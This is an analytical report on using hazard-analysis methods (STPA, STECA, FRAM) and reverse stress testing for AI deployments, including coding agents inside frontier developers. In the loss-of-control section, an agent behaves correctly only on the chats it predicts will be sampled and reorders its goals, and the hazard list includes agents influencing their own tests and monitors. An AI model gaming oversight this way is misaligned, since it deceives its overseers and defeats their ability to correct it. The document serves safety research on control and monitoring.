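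The insulin case shows why analysing a system within one boundary may not be enough. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in the artificial pancreas's operation, nearly all of which involved giving too much or too little insulin. None concerned unfair treatment. Yet one reason for building the controller was that clinical trials often exclude people from minority groups or with several illnesses, so standard doses may suit them poorly. At the design stage, the analysts found a scenario in which developers train the algorithm on similarly narrow data and repeat the mistake. An analysis of the pump alone would have identified a wrong dose, but not which patients were most likely to receive it.

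Standard STPA handled the pump example with little change because the pump has a controller, a command and a measurable result. *RL-STPA* (2026), a later adaptation for reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems, says that the steps fit engineered components well but that analysts must reinterpret them when a trained neural network makes the decisions.

The sepsis alarm prompted a different change, because its place in the diagram depends on hospital rules. If physicians may ignore the alarm, it is feedback, and the physician is at the top. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a controller above the physician, though the software is the same. The analyst drew both versions. STPA has always allowed one part to be both a controller and a controlled process, but under PHASE, analysts should also check whether the roles change with how people use the system. The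 retailer's monitor would change roles in the same way if a new policy required the supervisor to suspend the agent at every alert.

The last adaptation adds scenarios in which a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. A developer might retrain an image model so that it can draw things its filters were not designed to block, or an insulin controller might change its dosing as it learns from a patient. PHASE describes these scenarios as unique to AI and says that traditional STPA does not usually consider them because it deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed.

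Their cases give only modest support for that claim. The seven scenarios they list for the running insulin controller include bad training, a faulty glucose sensor and a damaged pump, but none in which the controller's behaviour changes after it enters service. Ordinary STPA also covers beliefs that go out of date, like the one about the catalyst at Moerdijk. With AI, such changes happen more often and are harder to see. A plant's operators know when they have bought a new catalyst, but a developer may not know what a retrained model can now do.

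Carlucci and colleagues address the same worry for coding agents with two constraints. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. These constraints give engineers something to design for, but meeting them depends on being able to measure the model's capabilities.

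### The sepsis alarm, from loss to scenario

Late-onset sepsis begins after an infant's first week and is usually caused by bacteria from the surroundings. It is hard to recognise because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore give antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm infants who do not need them. The Dutch model is meant to detect the disease before a doctor suspects it.

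One path through the analysis runs as follows:

- **Loss:** A preterm infant dies or suffers injury.
- **Hazard:** An infant with sepsis goes without treatment.
- **Unsafe control action:** The physician does not order a blood test when an infant is developing sepsis.
- **Loss scenario:** The model misses the case and raises no alarm. The physician takes the silence as a sign that the infant is well, and waits.

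The PHASE analysts worded the hazard as a late diagnosis by the physician. That is closer to an unsafe control action, because it names a controller's mistake instead of a state of the whole system. Wording the hazard as "an infant goes without treatment" would also cover a correct diagnosis followed by a delay at the pharmacy, which an analyst looking only for late diagnoses would probably overlook.

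The same hazard can also arise if the model raises so many false alarms that physicians stop paying attention to them, or if a physician doesn't understand what an alarm means and orders the wrong test. The hospital can trace each scenario back through the diagram to see whether it needs better data, a better model or better staff training. It may need more than one, because a gap in the data and a physician's misunderstanding can combine to cause the hazard.

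The PHASE paper argues that auditing only the model or its data would miss this kind of hazard. The model could pass accuracy and fairness tests, and an infant could still be harmed because a physician trusted the model too much or misread its output.

A calculation with invented figures supports them. Suppose that physicians working alone recognise 80 of every 100 sepsis cases in time, and that the model recognises 75. If the physicians stay as watchful as before, and the model's misses are unrelated to theirs, they will catch 20 of the 25 cases that the model misses, for a total of 95. But if they start ordering tests only when the alarm sounds, they will catch 75, fewer than they did without the model. The model's own detection rate is 75% in both situations, so the hospital could not distinguish them by measuring the model alone.

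One of the less clear-cut hazards is that the training data may contain signs of a physician's own suspicion. If physicians order extra tests when they suspect sepsis, the model could learn that extra tests predict sepsis. It would then score well on past records but raise an alert only after the physician was already worried, which defeats its purpose. A routine accuracy test would miss this, but an auditor could find it by checking when each item entered the record, without modelling the ward.

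So the claim holds against an audit that covers only the model's performance, but it doesn't show that a hospital needs STPA to find the problem. Specialists in human factors have long known that people can rely too much on automation, and a trial comparing wards with and without the alarm could measure the effect directly. STPA's advantage is that an analyst can raise the question before anyone relies on the model. But the example remains an argument about what an audit would miss, because the developers of PHASE did not commission an audit to compare with their analysis, and no physician was using the alarm.

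### From hazards to evidence

A hospital or a regulator may also want proof that someone has dealt with the hazards. For this purpose, *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) combines STPA with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use assurance cases to argue that a system is safe. Zhou and Chen use them to argue that an AI system meets ethical principles, and they tried their approach on a system that shortlists job applicants.

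Their worked example is transparency. One loss is that nobody can explain the system's choices to the people who use it, and one hazard is that its explanations are wrong. They rename unsafe control actions "unethical AI actions", which in this example means giving a wrong explanation. The causes they consider include an unsuitable method of explanation and inappropriate data. From these causes they derive requirements, such as that the system must display a measure of how faithfully each explanation reflects the factors that drove the result. Every requirement comes with a way to check it, and the AI supplier must submit evidence to an ethics expert.

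This last part is the distinct contribution, since STPA itself ends with scenarios and requirements and does not specify who must prove what to whom. The hazard analysis is less developed. Several of the listed losses are the absence of a document, which is better understood as a cause of harm than as a harm. Zhou and Chen also give examples of only two types of unsafe action, providing something and not providing it. They give none for timing, though a correct explanation is of little use to an applicant who receives it after the job has gone to someone else.

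Whoever draws the diagram influences which losses and controls appear in it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study in which participants did part of this work, starting from algorithm registers, the public lists in which governments describe the algorithms they use. A full STPA was too complex for the participants, so the researchers asked them only to map who and what controls the algorithm. The researchers then drew on the maps in their own STPA. Participants can add a missing regulator or complaints office this way, but the researchers still decide which commands count as unsafe.

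### Prompts for an AI system that may resist control

None of the PHASE cases involves an AI agent. When the controlled process is an agent, the analyst may have to consider that it understands its controller and acts to avoid control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for this situation. The paper defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to direct or restrain an AI system, whether this happens suddenly or over many years.

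They argue that STPA suits the problem because engineers already apply it to people, who can also be hard to understand and may deceive those in charge. For example, a chief executive controls an organisation that knows far more than any one person. But they concede that the comparison has limits, because an AI system may act much faster than people and deceive them on a larger scale.

Their framework starts from a single control loop, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI system. For each part of the loop, the researchers ask how a particular characteristic of AI could make control inadequate. They record the answers in a table that links each hazard to a type of scenario, a cause and the characteristic behind it. Analysts consult the table in the fourth step of an ordinary STPA. Regulators can instead start from a characteristic, such as deception, and use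 the table to see what harm it could do.

To demonstrate the table, they imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags possible bomb plots for human officers. Controllers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the agent's results with threats they learn about from other sources. If the agent performs badly, they can adjust it or take it out of service. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Four of the prompts, put as questions, apply as follows:

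| Part of the loop | Question for the analyst | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decisions | Do people depend on the AI system too much to restrict it? | The controllers know that the agent makes mistakes but keep relying on it |
| The controller's process model | Is the AI system more capable than the controller believes? | The agent develops new abilities, and the controllers keep using checks meant for a weaker system |
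| The controlled process | Could the AI system put its goals in a different order from the one intended? | Developers trained the agent to value privacy, so it does not flag chats that would identify people |
| Feedback | Could the AI system mislead the controller? | The agent predicts which chats the controllers will sample and behaves correctly only on those |

The sampling scenario shows how the parts of the loop affect each other. Every chat in the sample is genuine, and the controllers assess each one correctly, but they draw the wrong conclusion about the chats they did not see. This makes their process model wrong, so they leave the agent in service. In Thomas's classification, this is an unsafe command from bad feedback, but here the controlled process has caused the bad feedback deliberately. The agency would have to prevent the agent from predicting which chats will be sampled,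 or rely more on information the agent cannot influence, because checking the sample more carefully would not help.

An agent can also cause trouble without bad intentions. Suppose it learns to recognise plots from patterns that work better than the controllers' list of suspicious words. The controllers notice unflagged chats that contain those words, conclude that the agent is malfunctioning and order it to go back to the list. The order makes the agency more likely to miss a plot. Neither requiring the agent always to obey nor letting it follow its own judgement would solve this, because the controllers cannot tell from the missing flags whether it has found a better method or is hiding something. They would need to know why it did not flag those chats.

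The prompts cover only causes connected with AI, but some ordinary causes are just as important here. Suppose one unflagged chat in 10,000 contains a plot that the agent missed by mistake. Controllers who check 1,000 unflagged chats at random have less than a 10% chance of seeing a missed plot. The agent has not deceived anyone, but the feedback is too weak to show that it is missing plots. An analyst who used the AI prompts without doing the rest of the STPA could easily overlook this.

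Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but they were testing their own prompts on an invented system. They did not compare it with other methods, and they say that neither their table nor STPA is guaranteed to find every route to a loss. They leave open whether the approach would work for an AI system far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody could build an effective control structure for such a system, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build the system.

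The table also covers only systems in operation, with a human controller and no interaction between AI agents. It would not cover the insulin controller, because the AI system gives the commands in that case. It gives little detail on the managers and regulators above the human controller, although several prompts concern decisions they would make, such as whether an organisation could cope with switching its AI system off.

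## What did it find in AI agents deployed inside frontier developers?

Barrett and colleagues analysed an imaginary counter-terrorism agent, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already use agents to write their own software. An agent inside such a company may be able to change the shared code and computer systems the company depends on, perhaps including the programs that train and test the agent itself. Carlucci and colleagues published an analysis of the risks in June 2026.

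By their definition, a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably restrict, inspect, undo or stop these changes in time to prevent serious harm. So a developer with a working stop button can still lose control if people regularly press it too late.

### A developer assembled from public documents

The team had no access to a real developer's operations, so it modelled a generic developer using safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Californian and European law. Where the documents were incomplete, it made simplifying assumptions.

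The generic developer has several safeguards. It limits access to its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy a model. Monitoring programs scan the agents' work and pass a small share of it to human reviewers. Staff normally check code before it joins the shared codebase, and most commands that are not on a permitted list need their approval. Some agents run in sandboxes, which limit what they can access. Employees can report worrying behaviour, and a team investigates the reports. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether serious risks would remain despite these safeguards.

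Their control structure has three controllers, which can give seven commands between them. The codebase is at the bottom, as the main controlled process.

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an agent; replace its output with a more trusted model's |
| Software engineer | Stop an agent; instruct it through chat; change its permissions |
| AI coding agent | Write code; run commands on a computer |

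All six losses are the developer's: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the codebase and infrastructure. The team treated society as a separate, higher-level system, because combining it with the developer would have made the analysis too vague to produce requirements. But an analyst who followed the STPA handbook and asked everyone with a stake in the system would also have listed deaths outside the company. In this analysis, such deaths could appear only as damage to the company's reputation, revenue or legal standing.

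Carlucci and colleagues focused on intellectual property and human control. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) had already studied the theft of intellectual property by an internal research agent and found human and organisational causes as well as technical ones.

The eight hazards are:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company uses the agent's output without an effective independent check.
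- Critical monitoring information reaches people only after automated programs have filtered it.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
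- The company cannot safely shut the agent down or reverse its work, because other systems depend on it.

The team then considered each command under the four types of unsafe control action and listed 22 unsafe control actions. None belongs to the fourth type, which covers stopping too soon or continuing too long. That looks like an omission, because a limit on an agent's permissions lasts until someone lifts it, and an engineer could lift it too soon. The timing column is also blank for replacing the agent's output, although a late replacement could do as much harm as a late stop. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would identify more unsafe control actions.

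### A stop command that comes too late

In the one chain traced in detail, the losses are of intellectual property and of human control over the company's systems. The hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The unsafe control action is that the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced dangerous or harmful output.

The analysis gives two possible causes for a stop order that comes too late. In the first, the team correctly sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the order no longer helps. In the second, a warning exists but reaches the team late or not at all. The retailer's supervisor had both problems. Letting one person on duty stop an agent without further approval could fix the first problem, but not the second.

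The team's full list of scenarios, compiled with a language model's help, links two more causes to the late stop. The warning may arrive among so many routine messages that nobody notices it. Or automated systems may already have taken up the harmful code and passed it on, so stopping the agent no longer stops the harm. The company would then have to find and remove the code everywhere it had spread.

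The first scenario, like the retailer's delays, can happen without any part failing. Barrett and colleagues expected AI's speed to make badly timed commands especially hard to prevent.

The chain's weak point is that it links a late stop to the hazard of safeguards falling behind the model's capabilities. A late stop does not cause that. More likely, the safeguards fall behind first, which makes the stop late. An agent acting faster than its overseers is a much better fit, but the team's table does not connect that hazard with the late stop. The need for a faster response is the same either way, but an engineer who later traced that requirement back to its source would arrive at the wrong hazard.

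Developers have only partly published the figures that determine how late a stop might be. Carlucci and colleagues found a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's interaction and a human review. But agents can work on one task for hours. If monitoring begins only when a session ends, a harmful action in the first hour of an eight-hour session would go unreviewed for at least seven and a half hours.

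OpenAI has since changed its system. The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of output, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A central stop system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene.

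Together, these limits allow a little over an hour, and the stop itself accounts for about 1% of that. Making the stop system faster would therefore save almost no time. The hour does not include any time before the monitoring system notices the problem.

The limits are targets, and a real response can take longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee acknowledged an alert about an agent within three minutes, but the training run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

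### Who has the authority to say no?

STPA needs a control structure, but public documents describe one only in part. To find the gaps, the team used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA examines a concept of operations, a document outlining who will run a system, what they may do and how they will learn the results. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone has adequate responsibility for safety, and whether the controllers coordinate.

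Frontier developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' publications and the laws in force. When the team could not identify a controller or a source of feedback from these materials, it recorded a gap instead of guessing. It made an exception for practices so common in the industry that a failure to mention them would not suggest they were missing.

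In a second pass, the team compared the resulting requirements with research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. It judged whether the evidence showed that a developer met each requirement, showed that it didn't, or was inconclusive. The team listed every unknown as something for developers to disclose. The paper gives no count of these judgements, and its main findings come from the first pass.

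That pass produced about 50 items from a model with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. The companies have published a good deal about monitoring, access controls and code review, so most items in those areas concern whether a known safeguard is fast or thorough enough. The companies have published much less about who sets the rules and who can change them.

Four control actions have no named controller:

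- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments and summaries. It also requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. An outsider should therefore be able to find out who does this work.

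In five of the 21 relationships, the team also found no stated way for the controller to get feedback on the results. Two of these involve the executive in charge of safety, who decides how far to scale up models and can allow temporary internal use before a full audit. The retailer's policy team had the same problem.

A related gap is that the documents describe automated safeguards (sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automatic tests of security-relevant code) without saying who decides what each one should allow. Reviewers look at one code change at a time, and nobody in the published structure is responsible for noticing the combined effect of many small exceptions that are each sensible on their own.

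Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance of authority. The safety executive can expand a model's use before the audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart who can reduce it. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because their own table lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, no one is named as having the power to withdraw a model already in use when the company loses confidence in it.

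The team says that a gap in the public record may not exist inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access to one internal model after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, so someone there evidently had the authority to do so. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that its safety, security and research teams all receive the most serious alerts and should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem. This partly fills the gap, but each team might assume that another will act, a possibility that also appears among the STPA scenarios.

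Another drawback of combining several companies into one generic developer is that it may look better governed on paper than any real company does. If one company has described its monitoring in detail and another its safety committee, the generic developer has both. An analyst would have to repeat STECA for each developer to check whether this is so.

### How ordinary work weakens safeguards

The third method examines how a structure that works as designed could deteriorate. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, represents a system as a set of activities, called functions. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs before starting, the resources it uses, the rules that regulate it, and its time limits. One function's output often becomes another's input or one of the rules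 that regulate it. Everyday variations in several functions can then combine to cause harm, even though nothing has gone noticeably wrong in any of them.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. An engineer develops software with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept the code, and a monitoring team checks what the agent did. The company provides computing infrastructure and sets policies. The decision to accept code depends on the engineer's submission, the agent's work, the review rules and the risk score from monitoring. But the documents available to the researchers described monitoring that took place after a session, so the score might arrive after reviewers had accepted the code.

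The analysis produced four patterns.

**Correlated drift.** A company's policies affect the engineer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitor at once. Over several months, managers grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but pressures such as the wish to work faster and weariness with false alarms all push towards weaker control.

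Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each miss one harmful change in 10, and their misses are unrelated. One harmful change in 1,000 will get past all three. If each starts to miss two in 10, eight in 1,000 will get through, so doubling each safeguard's miss rate raises the overall risk eightfold. If they also come to miss the same changes, up to 200 in 1,000 will get through.

Growing use makes the drift worse. Anthropic has described a review capacity of about 30 summaries a week. If the agents' work doubled and that capacity stayed the same, the share of the work that people see would halve.

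When a company replaces its model with a better one, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring is still suited to the old model. This mismatch is most likely when staff receive the new model before the company has finished testing it. OpenAI's paused model is a partial example, because the company's existing tests missed failures that appeared when the model worked for long periods.

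**Codebase saturation.** The agent reads the existing code before writing more, and reviewers use the same code to judge what is normal. As the agent contributes more code, tests and documentation, its habits become part of that standard. If it tends to make a particular mistake, the tests that should catch that mistake may eventually contain it too.

The agent submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only whether the code does what the agent intended, not whether that was a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues say that giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because even careful readers are influenced by what they read first. A developer could test the claim by planting errors in the code, showing the explanation to only some reviewers, and comparing how many errors each group finds.

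The team also reports discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. These exclusions are reassuring, because people can find a story of gradual decline in almost any diagram with enough arrows.

FRAM was an awkward fit in other ways. Its users normally watch people at work, because actual work often differs from written procedures, but Carlucci and colleagues had only the published procedures. The method also assumes that machines behave more consistently than people. The team had to drop this assumption because an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's, and the agent produces it much faster. The patterns also don't cover agents that deliberately work against their safeguards.

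### Three methods or a larger diagram?

Carlucci and colleagues argue that the methods work best together, in the order STECA, STPA, FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. Their findings still connect across the methods. Using STECA, they found that nobody is publicly named as keeping the safeguards' rules up to date, and they used FRAM to describe the drift that could follow. Using STPA, they identified the hazard that an agent might influence the tests used to judge it, and they used FRAM to suggest how this could happen through everyday coding.

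But some of what the companion methods added was missing from the STPA only because its diagram was small. None of the seven commands is for setting an alert threshold, approving a new model or accepting code into the codebase. An analyst could have added a policy team with the command "approve a new model for internal use" and asked what would happen if the team gave it before the monitoring was ready. The analyst would then have found the problem of the sudden model change without using FRAM, and would also have had a more convincing cause for the hazard of mismatched safeguards than a late stop.

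The team deliberately kept the diagram simple, because a complete one would have been too dense for an exploratory study. As a result, it puts monitoring staff, incident investigators and everyone else responsible for oversight in a single box, and omits the commands and reports that pass between them. A table of unsafe control actions also does not readily show gradual drift, in which many acceptable decisions add up to an unacceptable one, because it deals with one command at a time.

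The team says that all three methods found problems that an analysis of the model alone would have missed. This is almost true by definition, since testing a model cannot reveal that nobody has the job of reporting incidents. It is less clear whether older methods such as fault trees and FMEA would have missed them too, because Carlucci and colleagues ruled those out based on how they work, without trying them on the same developer.

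The paper acknowledges that the public record cannot confirm whether any of the hazards or patterns occurs in a real company. That would require records of how the company's safeguards perform over time. The paper also does not rank the eight hazards, because without data on how often each might occur or how much harm it would do, a ranking would have relied on invented figures that looked more precise than they were. A developer that wanted to know which hazard to tackle first would have to use its own incident records.

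Some of the 50 items may also be out of date, at least for OpenAI. The team drew on the company's older Preparedness Framework but did not cite the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to accompany it. In November, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Two levels of disclosure

Carlucci and colleagues want developers to disclose two kinds of information. The first is structural information, such as who can pause a model and what feedback they receive. A sufficiently detailed description of the company's controls could supply this, and Californian and European rules already require developers to publish safety frameworks. The second is operational information that shows whether the controls still work. For example, a company might have an excellent written review procedure, but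 its reviewers might have time to read only a fraction of the code. Current regulation does not generally require developers to report this operational information.

The operational measures they propose include:

- the share of agent activity that the monitoring covers
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the amount of code from agents compared with the reviewers' capacity
- the quality of a sample of reviews
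- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

Publishing all this in full could expose weaknesses in a company's security, so the team proposes that developers publish only combined or redacted figures. Developers would give the complete data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an independent firm.

The choice of public figures would matter. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert was acknowledged after three minutes, but the run ended about two and a half hours after the alert. Carlucci and colleagues ask for the second figure, which is the only one of the two that shows the late stop. Even so, a public average could hide it. If a company stopped 99 agents in 10 minutes each and one in 150 minutes, the average would be 11.4 minutes. The public figures should therefore include the longest delay, or at least the share of cases that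 exceeded the company's own limit.

The proposal also doesn't define the auditor's powers. In STPA's terms, the auditor receives feedback but has no command to give. If the auditor found that reviewers could no longer keep up with the agents, either the auditor or a regulator acting on the auditor's advice would need the power to make the developer slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

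## How does it differ from reverse stress testing built on components?

Reverse stress testing, a method from banking, also starts from a failure and works backwards. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts from a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates how much it would lose. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), part of the international guidelines for bank supervision, gives insolvency, a shortage of cash and a breach of regulatory ratios as examples of starting points for a reverse test.

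Both methods start from the loss, but the analyst then searches a different model of causes in each. In STPA, the model is a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. A reverse stress tester may search through market movements, a simulator or a list of parts that could break. The tester's choice of model determines whether they can find a loss that occurs when nothing has broken.

### Choosing the point of failure

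In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks. The *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter of its rulebook (2015) requires a bank to test its business plan to failure. The bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is unacceptably high, the bank must take steps to prevent or reduce it. For banks in the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) explain how to design a stress testing programme.

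The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015), the guidance that accompanies the British rule, defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. A bank could reach that point well before its money runs out if other firms refuse to trade with it. The PRA may ask a firm what level of resources would put it in that position. The retailer's limit of £50,000 a day serves the same purpose.

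In *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) describes an exercise in which it told 110 banks to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least three percentage points. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause the fall. A bank with a ratio of 15%, for example, had to find a scenario that would reduce it to 12% or lower. A three-point fall is somewhat larger than the typical fall in European banking crises of the past 15 to 20 years, which was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

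Many scenarios can lead to the same loss, so the tester needs a way to choose among them. Some banks rely on expert judgement. Others use a probability model, and *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) says the main approach of this kind is to find the most likely conditions given that an extreme loss has occurred. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) presents a method for finding the combination of market shocks most consistent with both the chosen loss and how those markets have moved together in the past. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, rather than the most likely one.

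A tester cannot find a scenario that depends on something missing from the model. Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some banks in the ECB exercise had focused mainly on tariffs. Only about a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Some of the others may have considered it and judged it less relevant to them, but the count does not distinguish them from banks that never thought of it. The Basel Committee tells banks to explain and document any important risk they leave out, but this helps only with risks they have already identified.

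### Eight combinations

A component-based reverse stress test uses a method from reliability engineering that none of these regulators requires of banks. The tester lists the parts, gives each one a working and a failed state, and searches for the combinations that produce the loss. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The three main parts of the refund operation are the agent, the monitor and the supervisor. The agent works if it pays refunds according to its policy documents. The monitor and the supervisor work if they do their jobs within their time limits. The tester reasons that wrong refunds can exceed the retailer's £50,000 limit only if the agent fails and nobody stops it, which requires the monitor or the supervisor to fail too.

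| Agent | Monitor | Supervisor | Tester's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Working | Safe |
| Working | Working | Failed | Safe |
| Working | Failed | Working | Safe |
| Working | Failed | Failed | Safe |
| Failed | Working | Working | Safe |
| Failed | Working | Failed | Loss |
| Failed | Failed | Working | Loss |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Loss |

The retailer should know about the three losses in the table, which are real dangers. But the coffee machine policy case belongs in the top row. The agent follows a document that names no product, the monitor checks on the hour, and the supervisor acts within the time allowed. The tester judges this case "safe", even though the retailer can lose £100,000.

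The test misses the loss because it treats a slow safeguard as equivalent to an instant one. The tester assumed that a working monitor and a working supervisor would prevent the loss, but they can take 100 minutes to stop the refunds. Even if the agent counts as failed because it applies coffee machine terms to toasters, the case moves to the fifth row, where the same assumption still makes the verdict "safe". Adding the policy document as a fourth part, either clear or ambiguous, would double the number of rows without changing that assumption.

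Adding probabilities would make the result look more precise without correcting it. Suppose that each part is in its failed state on one day in 100, independently of the others. The probability of a loss on a given day is then:

0.01 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.0002

That is about one day in 5,000. But all three parts work on 97% of days, and the tester has counted all of those days as safe.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If the agent and the monitor run on the same AI model and always fail together, the probability of a loss rises 50-fold, to one day in 100. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this problem for groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. They conclude that adding more agents does not dilute the shared risk, however large the group.

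### Putting time into the model

The tester can repair the model by replacing "working" and "failed" with the time each step takes. Detection may take up to 60 minutes, the decision up to 30 and the suspension up to 10, so every part still meets its specification. The tester also adds the rate and average value of the wrong refunds to the model, multiplies the rate, value and total delay together, as the STPA analyst did, and counts any result above £50,000 as a loss.

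At 10 refunds a minute and £100 a refund, every combination that adds up to more than 50 minutes causes a loss. For example, detection might take 45 minutes, the decision 20 and the suspension five. Each step is well within its limit, but the retailer loses £70,000. The worst combination is the 100-minute, £100,000 case that the STPA analyst found.

The tester can also use this model to calculate breaking points. If the decision and the suspension take their full 40 minutes, the highest rate of wrong refunds that the retailer can tolerate depends on how often the monitor checks:

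| Time between checks | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 300 an hour |
| 30 minutes | 428 an hour |
| 10 minutes | 600 an hour |
| None (continuous monitoring) | 750 an hour |

If the agent issues more than 750 wrong refunds an hour, even a perfect monitor can't keep the retailer within its limit, and the retailer has to shorten the time allowed for the decision or the suspension. At 1,200 an hour, the retailer would reach its limit in 25 minutes, which is less time than the supervisor has to decide.

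Engineers already use reverse searches that include time. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents a method for finding the most likely path to a failure in a simulator that moves forward step by step. Its developers tried it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, searching for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) explains that the tester first defines the failure states. The search program is then penalised for any run that does not end in one of them, so it learns to steer the simulation towards failure.

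An extension of adaptive stress testing looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. The retailer could use it to compare the refund operation with and without a cap on refunds and find any new danger the cap creates. The tester does not need to know how the system works internally, but the simulator has to reproduce whatever causes the failure. If simulated alerts always reached the supervisor instantly, the search would never reveal the effect of a late one.

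A reverse stress test can therefore find an interaction failure. The refund example shows that checking combinations of broken parts is not enough, but not that STPA can find losses that a well-built stress test cannot.

STPA's advantage comes earlier, when someone decides what the model should contain. The analyst has to ask what would happen if each command came too late, and so routinely considers delays. A stress tester has to think of delays without that prompt, though regulators offer some help. When a bank plans how to avoid failure, the PRA expects it to consider how much time it would have to react.

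The retailer example is also invented, with delays included for the analyst to find. A real stress tester might include them without prompting, and a real STPA analyst might write "too late" in a table without adding up the minutes. No published study appears to have run both methods on the same AI deployment, so there is no evidence of how often either happens.

### What each method can add to the other

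STPA often leaves engineers to fill in a limit, such as the number of minutes after which a suspension comes too late. A reverse stress test gives them a systematic way to calculate that limit, including when several factors vary at once.

The stress tester can in turn use the STPA scenarios to choose what to vary. A late command becomes a delay, and missing feedback becomes a state in which the information never arrives. A controller's false belief becomes a difference between the real situation and the one the controller responds to. In the weeks after Christmas, for example, the monitor might treat the extra refunds as normal at one check and flag them only at the next. That would add an hour to the delay, and the retailer would lose £160,000 in 160 minutes even though the monitor had worked as specified.

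Some of the problems STPA finds have to be identified before anyone can calculate their effects. For example, the retailer's policy team never learns how the agent has applied the team's documents. A stress tester could estimate what this missing feedback costs, but only after someone had noticed the gap.

A stress test can also expose a weak model. In the ECB exercise, some banks needed much more severe shocks than others to reach the same fall in capital. Such a bank may be unusually safe, or its model may be too insensitive to shocks, which would concern the ECB. The table of eight combinations is ambiguous in the same way. Its model could not have shown a loss caused by delay, so a loss may be more likely than the need for two simultaneous failures suggests.

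The exercise also revealed a problem with how banks' recovery plans could interact. When the ECB asked banks how they would recover, 59% said they would suspend dividends or cut other payouts, and 40% said they would sell loan portfolios or other assets. The plans mostly looked reasonable on their own, but if many banks tried to sell at once in a crisis, they might not get the prices they expected. A bank that modelled only itself could not find this problem, and neither could an STPA analyst who drew the boundary around a single bank, because the diagram would not include the other sellers.

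### Decisions without probabilities

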